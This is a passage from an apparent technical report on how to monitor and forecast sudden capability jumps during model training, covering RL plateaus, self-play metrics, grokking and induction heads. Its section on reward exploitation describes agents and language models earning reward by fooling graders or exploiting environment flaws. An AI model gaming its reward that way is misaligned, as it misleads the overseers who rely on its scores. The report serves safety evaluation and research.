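The clearest abrupt gains come from the programming experiments in *RL Grokking Recipe*. The researchers built a set of tasks called DELTA. Some of the tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept every tape that contains a given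 sequence of colours.

Before RL, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. With no successes in 12,800 attempts, its average pass rate was probably below about 0.02%. RL with a pass-or-fail reward therefore had almost no successes to learn from and made no progress.

The researchers then added a warm-up phase in which the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This partial score stopped improving after about 100 steps, and the model still solved fewer than one puzzle in 10,000 attempts. But when they went back to the pass-or-fail reward, the model could learn from those rare successes. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole family of puzzles.

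The researchers report that 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 processors. At that speed, the plateau lasted about 32 hours, and a team that tested the model once a day would have gone more than 300 steps between tests.

This climb is far steeper than the smooth curves described above. Even if the rise from 1% to 90% had taken another 450 steps, the S-shaped formula would need a *B* of about 10 to fit it, compared with 1.7 in the run by Khatri and colleagues. Fitting the formula during the plateau would not have predicted the climb, because points close to zero are compatible with almost any ceiling and with a midpoint anywhere in the future.

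The same pattern appeared on a second family of Manufactoria puzzles, with a 14-billion-parameter model from a different developer, and on a task in which the model writes programs that simulate bouncing balls. On the bouncing-ball task, the pass rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The model needed no warm-up for this task because it could already solve a few of the problems. On the second puzzle family, performance climbed and then collapsed as training continued. The most capable checkpoint may therefore come from the middle of a run, and a team that tests only the final model could miss capabilities that an earlier checkpoint had.

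The timing of the jump depended on the training method. Reusing the model's earlier successful answers made the jump happen earlier but slowed the climb that followed. Showing the model which test cases it had failed also made the jump happen earlier, but made training less stable. So if developers change the method between runs, a plateau of 450 steps in one run is little help in predicting how long the plateau will last in the next.

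These experiments show that RL can produce a sudden jump in a language model's performance, but the researchers chose narrow puzzles that the model could almost never solve at first. Strict scoring may also explain part of the abruptness.

There is also some evidence that jumps like this add more to what a model can do than smooth gains of the same size. Cheng and colleagues compared their model's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics. Over 16 attempts per question, the trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct methods, down from 3.24, and only 12.7% of its answers used a method missing from the original model's 16 attempts. Much of the improvement probably came from choosing good methods more often. In the Manufactoria case, by contrast, the original model had found no solution in thousands of attempts, so testing it before RL would have given no sign of what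 it could soon learn.

### Why some runs climb steadily and others jump

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the spread of difficulty among the training tasks. If the tasks cover every level of difficulty, progress on each level helps the model start on the next. If there is a wide gap between levels, the model masters the easier tasks and then seems to stop improving, sometimes for a very long time.

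They worked this out mathematically for a simple task. The model receives a starting state and must apply a list of *L* operations in order. It already knows how to carry out a single operation, and RL only has to teach it to find the right one at each step. It earns a reward only if the final state is correct. Longer lists are harder because the model has more chances to make a mistake.

Let *q* stand for the model's reliability at each step, which is roughly its chance of getting that step right. Its success rate on the whole list is then about *q*^*L*, and the strength of the learning signal is proportional to:

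*q*^*L* · (1 − *q*)

The signal is weak when nearly all attempts in a group fail or nearly all pass. When *q* is 0.7, the model succeeds on 17% of five-step lists, 0.5% of fifteen-step lists, and about four in a million lists of 35 steps. Practice on the short lists raises *q*. When *q* reaches 0.9, the model gets 21% of the fifteen-step lists right, so these now provide plenty of signal while the short ones still have room for improvement. Huang and colleagues call this a relay.

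If the short and long lists differ too much in length, learning on the short ones doesn't carry the model smoothly to the long ones. Longer lists contain more wrong operations, so at any point in training the model is less likely to pick the right operation at each step than on a short list. By the time it can occasionally finish the long lists, it is almost perfect on the short ones, so they provide almost no learning signal. The model keeps getting better at finding the right operation, but extremely slowly. The reward doesn't reflect this improvement because it is already close to its maximum on the short lists and still close to zero on the long ones. Once the model starts to solve the long lists, they provide a strong signal and the reward rises sharply.

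Huang and colleagues proved that this happens in their simplified model. They measured the plateau from when the model succeeds on 99% of lists of one length to when it succeeds on 1% of lists of the next length. When the gaps between lengths are wide, the plateau grows as a power of the number of possible states, while the climb from 1% to 99% is much shorter. The exponent is smaller when the gaps are moderate, and it also depends on a constant that describes how firmly the model has learned the single operations. If that constant is 5, for example, the plateau grows as the fourth power of the number of states when the gaps are wide, but no faster than the 0.43 power when each list is twice as long as the one before.

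The theorem describes what happens as the number of states becomes very large, so it can't give the length of a plateau in a real run. Huang and colleagues therefore tested the idea on language models with multiplication problems, which get harder with more digits. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on different mixtures and tested it every 25 steps on 200 problems of each length.

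When training included problems of every length from three to nine digits, accuracy rose on one length after another, each soon after the previous length had improved substantially. When training included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy plateaued for a long time before the next length improved, and accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero to the end. The mixture without gaps contained fewer problems of each length, so the amount of practice on nine-digit problems can't explain the difference. A 4-billion-parameter model showed the same contrast between a mixture of 4, 6 and 10 digits and one of 4, 10 and 18, although the hardest problems also differed between those two mixtures.

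This is good evidence that gaps cause plateaus, but weaker evidence that every plateau ends in a jump, because the hardest tasks in the wide-gap mixtures showed no jump within the 1,000 steps. It is unclear how to recognise a wide gap in advance. In a small test of the original task, the relay worked when each list was three times as long as the last. In multiplication, the gap from three digits to six was too wide, even though the number of digits only doubled. The work may grow faster than the digit count, since multiplying two six-digit numbers by hand takes 36 single-digit products, compared with nine for two three-digit numbers.

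An intermediate task has to use the right skill as well as have the right difficulty. In another experiment in *RL Grokking Recipe*, the researchers skipped the partial-credit warm-up and trained the model on easier puzzles first, trying two families of similar difficulty. One involved recognising patterns of colours, and after learning it the model mastered the target puzzles, which also require finding a sequence of colours. The other involved treating the colours as digits of a number, and the model then made little progress on the target. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory, which varies only the length of a task, leaves out these differences in skill.

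### What averaging does to both patterns

Most reward curves average over many tasks, so they can hide a jump just as the total loss does. If a model suddenly learned to solve 20 of the 1,000 test problems used by Khatri and colleagues, the overall pass rate would rise by 0.02, which is no more than their margin of error. A separate curve for those 20 problems would rise from 0 to 1.

An average can also create a false ceiling. In an equal mixture of three-, six- and nine-digit multiplication, a model that has mastered only the three-digit problems has an average pass rate of about one third. An S-shaped fit to the flattened curve would put the ceiling near 0.33, but the average would double if the model later learned six-digit multiplication. A fitted ceiling therefore reflects the tasks on which the model is already making progress, and it may be too low if other tasks start to improve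 later. In a mixture of all seven lengths from three to nine digits, each newly learned length adds only about 0.14 to the average, and if the model learns several lengths at overlapping times, the average can appear to rise steadily.

A jump can still show up in an average over many tasks. The bouncing-ball experiment mixed six kinds of simulation problem, and the average over all six jumped. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to write stable code for collisions, which all the simulations need. A jump is most likely to show up in the average when many of the tasks depend on the same missing skill.

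A smooth overall trend sometimes hides changes in a particular ability. Zheng and colleagues found that agents in Craftax first earned points mainly by fighting enemies, and later learned to enter a dungeon, which gave more points. They stopped fighting while they were learning this. For a while, a smaller network outperformed a larger one, before the order reversed again. None of this showed in the overall relationship between compute and Elo rating. The success rate on each achievement would have been far more informative for tracking a particular skill.

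Mixing tasks changes what the model learns as well as how the curve looks. The multiplication results suggest that adding easier tasks can help a model reach harder ones. But *RL Grokking Recipe* points out that each hard problem comes up rarely in a large pool, so the model may take much longer to build on an occasional success. A jump that appears when training on one narrow family of tasks might come later in a broad mixture, or not at all. The researchers recommend a separate plot for the problems that the model never solves at the start.

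Separate curves are noisier, as Cheng and colleagues found with single benchmarks. But when Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming together, each subject followed its own smooth curve. A team can use the average to judge whether the whole run is on course, and the separate curves to look for jumps.

### Telling a plateau from a failed run

A long stretch of zero reward may end in a jump or continue until the developers give up, and the reward curve during that stretch looks the same in both cases. DELTA reports both outcomes. On one family of Manufactoria puzzles, the partial-credit warm-up raised the share of test cases passed a little and then stalled, but the model eventually mastered the family. On a harder family, the warm-up had much the same effect, but the model never began to produce complete solutions.

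Neither curve fitting nor language models have solved this problem. Zhao and colleagues also included runs that eventually failed in their forecasting tests, and no method could reliably tell these from healthy runs in advance, even with access to the settings and code. Not all of the failed runs were plateaus of the DELTA kind, so the result doesn't prove that such plateaus are impossible to interpret, but it gives little reason to trust anyone's judgement of a flat curve.

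Counting rare successes is probably the best available check. The DELTA runs made 768 attempts per step, so a pass rate of 0.01% means one success about every 13 steps, which looks like zero on an ordinary plot. Over 100 steps, that rate gives about eight successes, and if there are 20 in the next 100 steps, the model is very likely making progress. But some of these successes may be worthless. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, most early reward on long tasks comes from lucky guesses, where the final answer is right despite mistakes along the way, and the model learns almost nothing useful from them.

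Easier tasks that use the same skill also provide some evidence. If the model is still improving on them, the relay may soon reach the harder task. If it has already mastered them and the next task is much harder, the theory predicts a long wait. It also predicts that successive plateaus will have roughly similar lengths, so the first could be used to estimate the second, but nobody has tested this on a large model.

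Even a plateau that lasts for the whole run shows only that the model did not learn the task under those conditions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit multiplication. Qwen3-4B learned nothing from the pass-or-fail reward on the Manufactoria puzzles until it had trained for about 100 steps with partial credit. So if a model gets no reward on a dangerous task, a safety team can't assume it would still fail with more training, a different reward or a few well-chosen easier tasks.

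## Measuring progress when the tasks change with the learner

The runs in the last section mostly kept the same kind of task throughout, so a higher pass rate meant a better model. In open-ended training, the tasks or opponents get harder as the learner improves, and the reward measures only how well the learner performs on the current ones. The S-shaped fits don't help here because they assume fixed tasks. A team has to run separate tests to find out whether the learner is improving.

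### Why the reward stays level

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so a model that plays both sides always averages a reward of zero. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Over 400 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5.

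The average reward would also have been zero if the model had got worse. When Liu and colleagues left out a correction for one side's built-in advantage, such as moving first, their models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after 200 steps. Plotting each side's reward separately doesn't solve the problem. In noughts and crosses, for example, the first player has an advantage that shrinks as both sides learn to force a draw, so its reward falls while its play improves.

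Systems that write their own problems can have equally uninformative curves. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver tries each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of attempts that agree with that answer, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is:

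1 − 2 · |*p* − ½|

This is highest when half the attempts agree and zero when all of them do. The Solver then trains only on problems where three to seven of the ten attempts agreed, so its pass rate starts each round near one half no matter how much it has improved.

To see what was changing, Huang, Yu and colleagues saved 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and tested several versions of the Solver on all 600, marking their answers against GPT-4o's. The table gives the percentage correct.

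| Questions from | Before training | Solver after round 1 | Solver after round 2 | Solver after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 |

The Solver's score on the questions from its own round fell from 59.0 to 51.5 to 50.5 over three rounds because the questions got harder. When both were tested on the same questions, the round-3 Solver beat the round-1 Solver by 2 points on the round-1 set and 3.5 points on the round-3 set. Differences this small could be chance with only 200 questions, but the average on seven fixed mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 42.6 before training to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after the three rounds.

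Not every system aims for a pass rate of one half. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write and solve programming puzzles, with Python checking the answers. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if all or none of them do. With eight attempts, the reward is therefore highest for a puzzle that the model solves exactly once, which pushes the pass rate down. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, also reduces the question writer's reward for easy questions as the solver improves.

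The level of the learning curve depends heavily on how engineers select the tasks. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the generated problems that had passed verification. The researchers filter the problems by solve rate, then sample easy, medium and hard ones in the ratio 2:3:5. Switching to equal shares would probably raise the average reward before the model learned anything more.

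A flat curve can also accompany real stagnation or decline. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports that self-play with smaller models often stops improving within a few rounds. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark average fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth round, and smaller models peaked earlier. By then the Solver was still rewarded for agreeing with itself, although only 42% of its majority answers were correct, down from 71% in the first round, as graded by Google's Gemini. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study that found self-play collapses by default if either the selection of training data or the link between reward and reality fails.

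### Sudden gains in hide-and-seek and chess

The best-known example of abrupt gains in self-play comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, the hiders received a reward of 1 at each time step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward, and neither team was rewarded for using the objects.

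After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps, and within 10 million more, the hiders were moving the ramps away and locking them in place. The researchers expected no more new strategies, but after about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything.

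Baker and colleagues report that 132 million games took 34 hours. At that speed, the hiders needed about two and a half hours to find their defence against ramps. The wait for box-riding lasted nearly three days, so a team that stopped watching after two days without a new strategy would have missed it.

The rewards swung when one side found a strategy that the other could not yet counter. But a swing shows only that one side has gained on the other, and a new skill can appear without one. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time. The researchers therefore also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. These measures changed with most of the strategies, but box-riding increased box movement only slightly.

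*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) found a similar burst in AlphaZero's chess training. In a run of a million steps, the program learned the basic value of the pieces between about 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000. At first, it gave four common replies to the king's pawn opening a combined probability of 20%, the same as any four of the twenty legal moves. By the end of the burst, that probability had risen to 80%. The program took up the king's pawn opening itself within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run.

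### Frozen opponents

The simplest remedy in a game is to save a checkpoint and keep it as an opponent that no longer learns. McGrath and colleagues played 1,000 games between AlphaZero's checkpoints at 32,000 and 64,000 steps, all from sharp, tactical openings. Counting a draw as half a win, the later checkpoint scored 89.1%. The checkpoint at 128,000 steps then scored 70.6% against the one at 64,000. The Elo formula converts such scores into a rating difference *d*:

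expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The two leads are 365 and 152 points, and the second interval was twice as long as the first. The rate of improvement therefore fell from about 11 points per thousand steps to about 2.4, a slowdown that the average self-play result could not have shown.

The formula also shows when a frozen opponent has stopped being useful. The last column of the table assumes that there are no draws.

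| Lead over the opponent | Expected score | Rise in score from 100 more Elo points | Standard error of the lead after 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 14 percentage points | 11 Elo points |
| 400 | 91% | 3.8 percentage points | 19 Elo points |
| 800 | 99% | 0.4 percentage points | 55 Elo points |

The same improvement raises the score more than thirty times as much at the top of the table as at the bottom. A learner that improves steadily will therefore seem to level off, and an acceleration that begins when it is already 800 points ahead will hardly show. Measuring an 800-point lead as precisely as an even match takes about 25 times as many games, so it is more efficient to freeze a new opponent before the lead reaches about 400 points.

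The learner should play both the old and the new opponent for a while, to check that the two scales agree. If the new opponent is 380 points above the old one and the learner is 150 above the new one, the learner's games against the old opponent should put it 530 points above that opponent. Errors build up with each change of opponent. If each change adds a standard error of 19 points, ten changes have a combined standard error of about 60.

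Adding the leads also assumes that a player who beats the latest opponent would beat all the earlier ones. This assumption can fail, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a learner may then cycle through the same strategies while beating each new opponent. Testing every checkpoint against all earlier opponents reveals the cycling, because some of them start winning again.

A learner that beats all its old opponents may have learned only how to beat those opponents. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. Programs that evolved against a single opponent could, between them, beat or draw with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28%. When each new program had to defeat all the previous champions, later programs did better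 across the range of human-written ones. Kumar and colleagues could measure this because they had kept the human-written programs out of training, which is a good reason to keep some outside opponents for testing as well as old checkpoints.

### Fixed tasks and difficulty ladders

For models that write their own problems, a fixed set of held-out tasks serves the same purpose as a frozen opponent. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested their models on such tasks during training and found that the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving after 200 steps, while a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to have levelled off.

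A test set can influence training even if the model never practises on it. In *CompassPlay* (2026), the model that writes the problems gets a higher reward when training on them would change the solver in a similar direction to training on a fixed set of outside problems. This reward beat the one used in Absolute Zero by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. But because the reward depends on the outside set, researchers need a different set to measure progress.

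The grading has to stay fixed too. The *R-Zero* project page gives the untrained 4-billion-parameter model a score of 37.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, while the paper gives the same model 50.6. The difference presumably comes from how the researchers ran or graded the test. Training adds about 14 points by the project page's figures and about 5 by the paper's. If the grading changed like this halfway through a run, the curve would show a jump of 13 points.

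Fixed test sets saturate, just as opponents do. Before training, the R-Zero model scored 88% on the easiest of its seven mathematics benchmarks and about 10% or less on the two hardest. Nearly three quarters of its total gain came from three benchmarks on which it had started between 38% and 68%. Developers face the same problem when they compare successive models on benchmarks where scores are already near the maximum.

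A difficulty ladder avoids this by grading tasks into many levels, so that some tasks are always moderately hard for the learner. The multiplication problems in the last section make a natural ladder, with one level for each number of digits. A team can then plot when the pass rate at each level reaches 50%. The levels need to be close together, or a steadily improving learner will appear to stall between them and then jump.

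The levels also have to be in the right order. The three sets of R-Zero questions would work poorly as levels, because before training the model scored higher on the second set (52.5) than on the first (48.0). Even in the right order, levels may be unevenly spaced, and a learner may advance faster only because the next levels are closer together. One way to even out the spacing is to treat each task as an opponent that a model beats by solving it. Several reference models attempt every task, and the Elo formula gives each task a rating based on their results.

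### Tests outside the training domain

A gain on a different kind of task is good evidence that the learner has done more than adapt to its own opponents or questions. The two main models in *Absolute Zero* trained only on programming puzzles, yet their average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

The absence of such a gain is much weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents some extra training on each of five other tasks in the same simulated world. The agents learned faster and finished with higher scores than both comparison groups on only three of the five, and the differences were small. The researchers also tested checkpoints from each phase of the game. Performance on the navigation tasks, which require memory, improved as training went on, but performance on the object-moving tasks did not track the agents' progress through the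 strategies. Most of the new strategies involved moving objects, so a team relying on those tests could have missed several jumps.

### When the reward jumps but the skill does not

Reward exploitation means earning the reward without doing what its designers intended. It can produce a very steep curve, because one trick may work on many tasks at once.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes experiments with nine flawed rewards in four environments. Some gave the wrong weights to the right goals, such as shorter commutes and smoother driving. The researchers trained agents on each flawed reward and then scored them on the intended one. As the models became more capable, the intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and behaviour changed sharply in four. The experiments compared separately trained agents, so they don't show how suddenly exploitation begins within a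 run. But they suggest that a reward that worked for one model may fail abruptly for a larger successor.

Self-generated training has additional weak points because the model also influences the tasks. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that a task writer rewarded for medium difficulty often produces badly posed or unsolvable tasks that only look difficult, and uses a filter to reject them. But in *Tool-R0*, small models occasionally wrote tasks that passed the automatic checks and were still of little use for training. *J-Zero* (2026) also trains the judge that scores the answers, so the reward could rise just because the judge has become more lenient. A team can check for this by having the new judge rescore old answers, since higher scores would show that the judge has changed.

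The most useful check on a sudden rise is a second score that isn't used in the reward. Such a score would have exposed the failed run mentioned earlier, in which accuracy fell while the reward rose. Hidden test cases can also make exploitation harder. In one type of *Absolute Zero* puzzle, the model has to write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The model gets only half of the examples, and the program must also work on the rest, so the model can't succeed by listing the answers it was given.

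If the second score stays flat, the model may still have learned something real but narrow. New tasks of the same type help distinguish this from exploitation if the team grades them independently. Someone should also read a random sample of the answers that have started to earn reward. If none of 30 sampled answers uses a trick, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of all such answers do. If the team finds a trick, it can correct the grader and rescore the saved answers to see how much of the rise remains.

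An exploit can also be a real skill. Box-riding worked only because the simulator let agents push themselves along while holding the box they stood on, and Baker and colleagues list it among the ways their agents exploited flaws in the environment. It would be useless in the real world, but the agents had still learned to combine a ramp and a box in a way the researchers had not foreseen. A language model that learns to fool its grader may not have improved at mathematics but may have become better at finding weaknesses in software. A safety team should discard the inflated mathematics score and test the model's ability to find such weaknesses.

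## Watching for known precursors: evidence from grokking and induction heads

Loss, reward and test scores all measure a model's outputs, and they can stay flat while the model changes substantially inside. Researchers understand this hidden change fairly well for grokking on small arithmetic problems and for the way language models learn to copy repeated text. In both cases, part of the mechanism forms before the ability appears, so a team that knew what to look for could get a warning.

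### A long plateau in modular arithmetic

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of such operations. In the best-known run, the network saw half of a division table for numbers below 97 and had to fill in the rest. It was almost perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and came close to full accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The loss on the unseen half rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, so anyone watching it would have had good reason to stop the run.

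The wait before the network generalised depended heavily on the amount of training data. On another table, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. On some operations, the network never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

In the grokking discussed here, the model has already mastered its training tasks during the plateau, so the training curve can't show further progress. Researchers also use the term for RL runs in which the model is still failing at its training tasks during the plateau.

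### What changed inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a similar network to see what it had learned. The single-layer network was trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its test accuracy rose sharply after roughly 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

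The finished network treats each number as an angle and adds numbers by adding angles. To add *a* and *b*, it gives each candidate answer *c* a score built from terms of this form:

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

The term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With a single frequency *k*, some wrong answers score almost as high, but the network adds the terms for five frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them. To check this, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance.

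They then built two measures of how much of the method the network has learned during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the method takes shape. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed from the output. It rises when the network starts to rely on the general method for answers it had memorised.

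| Epochs | Inside the network | Ordinary loss curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It builds the general method: excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall | Both flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | It sheds the memorised answers | Test loss drops suddenly |

Test accuracy moved last because the network contained both the memorised and the general solution for a long time. On an unseen pair, the memorising part still contributed output unrelated to the sum, which outweighed the right answer. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks every parameter. The general method works with smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favoured it and gradually removed the memorising part. This removal caused the sudden jump in test accuracy, after about 8,000 epochs of steady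 progress that neither ordinary curve had shown.

But Nanda and colleagues could not have warned of the jump during the run, because they took the five frequencies from the finished network. They also say they had no way to predict when the jump would come. A smoothly falling restricted loss is little help in predicting the timing unless someone knows how far it has to fall.

### A sign in the first 400 steps

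*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early signal that can be measured without a finished network. The researchers wanted to save computing time on runs that would never generalise. They had noticed that the loss often swings up and down in runs that later grok, so they trained small networks with many combinations of learning rate (the size of each training update) and weight decay. For each combination, they compared the strength of the swings over the first 400 steps with accuracy on unseen examples after 10,000 steps, and found that the two followed similar patterns. In one run, the network memorised its training data within 300 steps but generalised only around step 7,000, so a sign at step 400 would have come more than 6,000 steps in advance.

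The swings indicate whether grokking will happen, but not when. The evidence is mostly that two maps of the settings look alike, and there is no false-alarm rate. Notsawo and colleagues also note that a high learning rate can strengthen the swings without leading to grokking. A team could still use the signal to decide which flat runs to test more often. Other researchers look for warnings in the shape of the loss surface, as in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026). This approach would not require a known mechanism either.

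### Does grokking happen in language-model pretraining?

The arithmetic networks trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, whereas a language model usually trains on most of its text about once. Grokking also depends on the training conditions. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. So it is not obvious that grokking should occur in ordinary pretraining.

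Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They grouped training texts by when the loss on them settled, and benchmark questions by when the model began to get them consistently right. They then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they plotted, accuracy rose sharply some time after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts the model learned later. They conclude that grokking occurs in pretraining, but at different times for different material.

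The leaps are weak evidence, because any group of questions that the model started answering correctly at the same checkpoint will show a leap there. The delays are more informative, but they depend on how the researchers paired the groups.

Li and colleagues also propose an internal monitor that tracks the routes inputs take through the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. After the loss settled, similar inputs came to follow more similar routes. The distance between routes correlated with test accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98 in four subjects, while the training loss had no consistent relationship with accuracy. However, these correlations used at most ten checkpoints, all after accuracy had begun to rise. Any two quantities that drift steadily over a few points will correlate strongly, and a measure that moves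 along with accuracy gives no advance warning.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone. Their own experiment is smaller but better controlled. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They split the pairs by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text.

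On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models usually reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before the unfamiliar ones. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delay. The overall loss fell smoothly throughout training. A sixth pattern showed no delay. Muckatira and colleagues had started from 67 patterns and set most of them aside, many because the models learned them too early or never learned them well. So delayed generalisation does occur in pretraining, at least in small models, but these results don't show how common it is. They do suggest that a model that succeeds only on wording from its training data may be about to succeed more generally, which would be an easy early sign to check for.

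### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

A better-documented jump occurs early in the training of language models, when they learn to continue a sequence that has already occurred in the same text. If a model has read "The Dursleys" once in a story and reaches "The Durs" again, it can find what followed last time and predict "leys".

Models do this with attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The skill needs two of them, in different layers:

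- A previous-token head marks each token with the one before it, so that "leys" carries the information that it followed "urs".
- An induction head, in a later layer, takes the current token "urs", searches for an earlier token with that mark, finds "leys" and makes it more likely as the next token.

The induction head depends on the previous-token head's marks, and Kendiukhov notes that the heads form in that order.

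Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models during training. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from extra context. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference in loss rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. This means the typical probability given to the right token went from at most 16% higher at the later position to about 49% higher. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the total loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't link two heads across layers as induction heads require, showed none of these changes.

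To test whether the heads caused the gain, Olsson and colleagues changed the model design so that a single layer could do both steps. One-layer models then learned to use context, and deeper models learned it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain. For the largest models, they have only correlations, from about 15 checkpoints each.

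The bump is visible because copying helps predict so many tokens. It appears during the change, so researchers can use it to confirm a jump but not to predict one.

A team can predict roughly when the bump will come before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many different settings and fitted this formula for the number of steps *U* until induction heads form:

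*U* ≈ 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62)

*B* is the number of text sequences in each training step and *C* is the number of tokens in a sequence. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives about 2,800 steps when *B* is 16 and about 780 when *B* is 512. Model size made no significant difference. Predictions and observations, both counted in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. This strong correlation was possible only because the researchers could watch the same ability emerge repeatedly. The formula also gives the same answer for every run with the same settings.

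### Forecasting single runs

Howe tried to forecast the differences that such a formula can't capture. The 30 small models described at the start of the report each had two layers and learned an artificial language. In this language, the next token depended on the current one, and some passages were repeated at varying distances. Howe counted copying as learned once repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two tests in a row. An improvement of 2 nats makes the right token about seven times as probable. The alarm sounded when any head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attention to the previous token.

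Watching every head in the layer makes sense because an alarm tied to a single head might miss the change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found three previous-token heads in one small model, each of which could support at least one induction head.

Across the 30 runs, copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. This was a fairly mild test, because a forecaster who knew only that range could guess the middle and never be wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe used the first 15 runs to set a forecast interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and copying emerged within it in all of the other 15. The alarm cut the window of uncertainty from 1,750 steps to 300, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run.

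The loss alarm had a median lead of only 50 steps and was 25 steps late in the worst case, even though Howe had chosen its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. The slight improvement in copying before the jump didn't help predict when the jump would come either (correlation −0.03).

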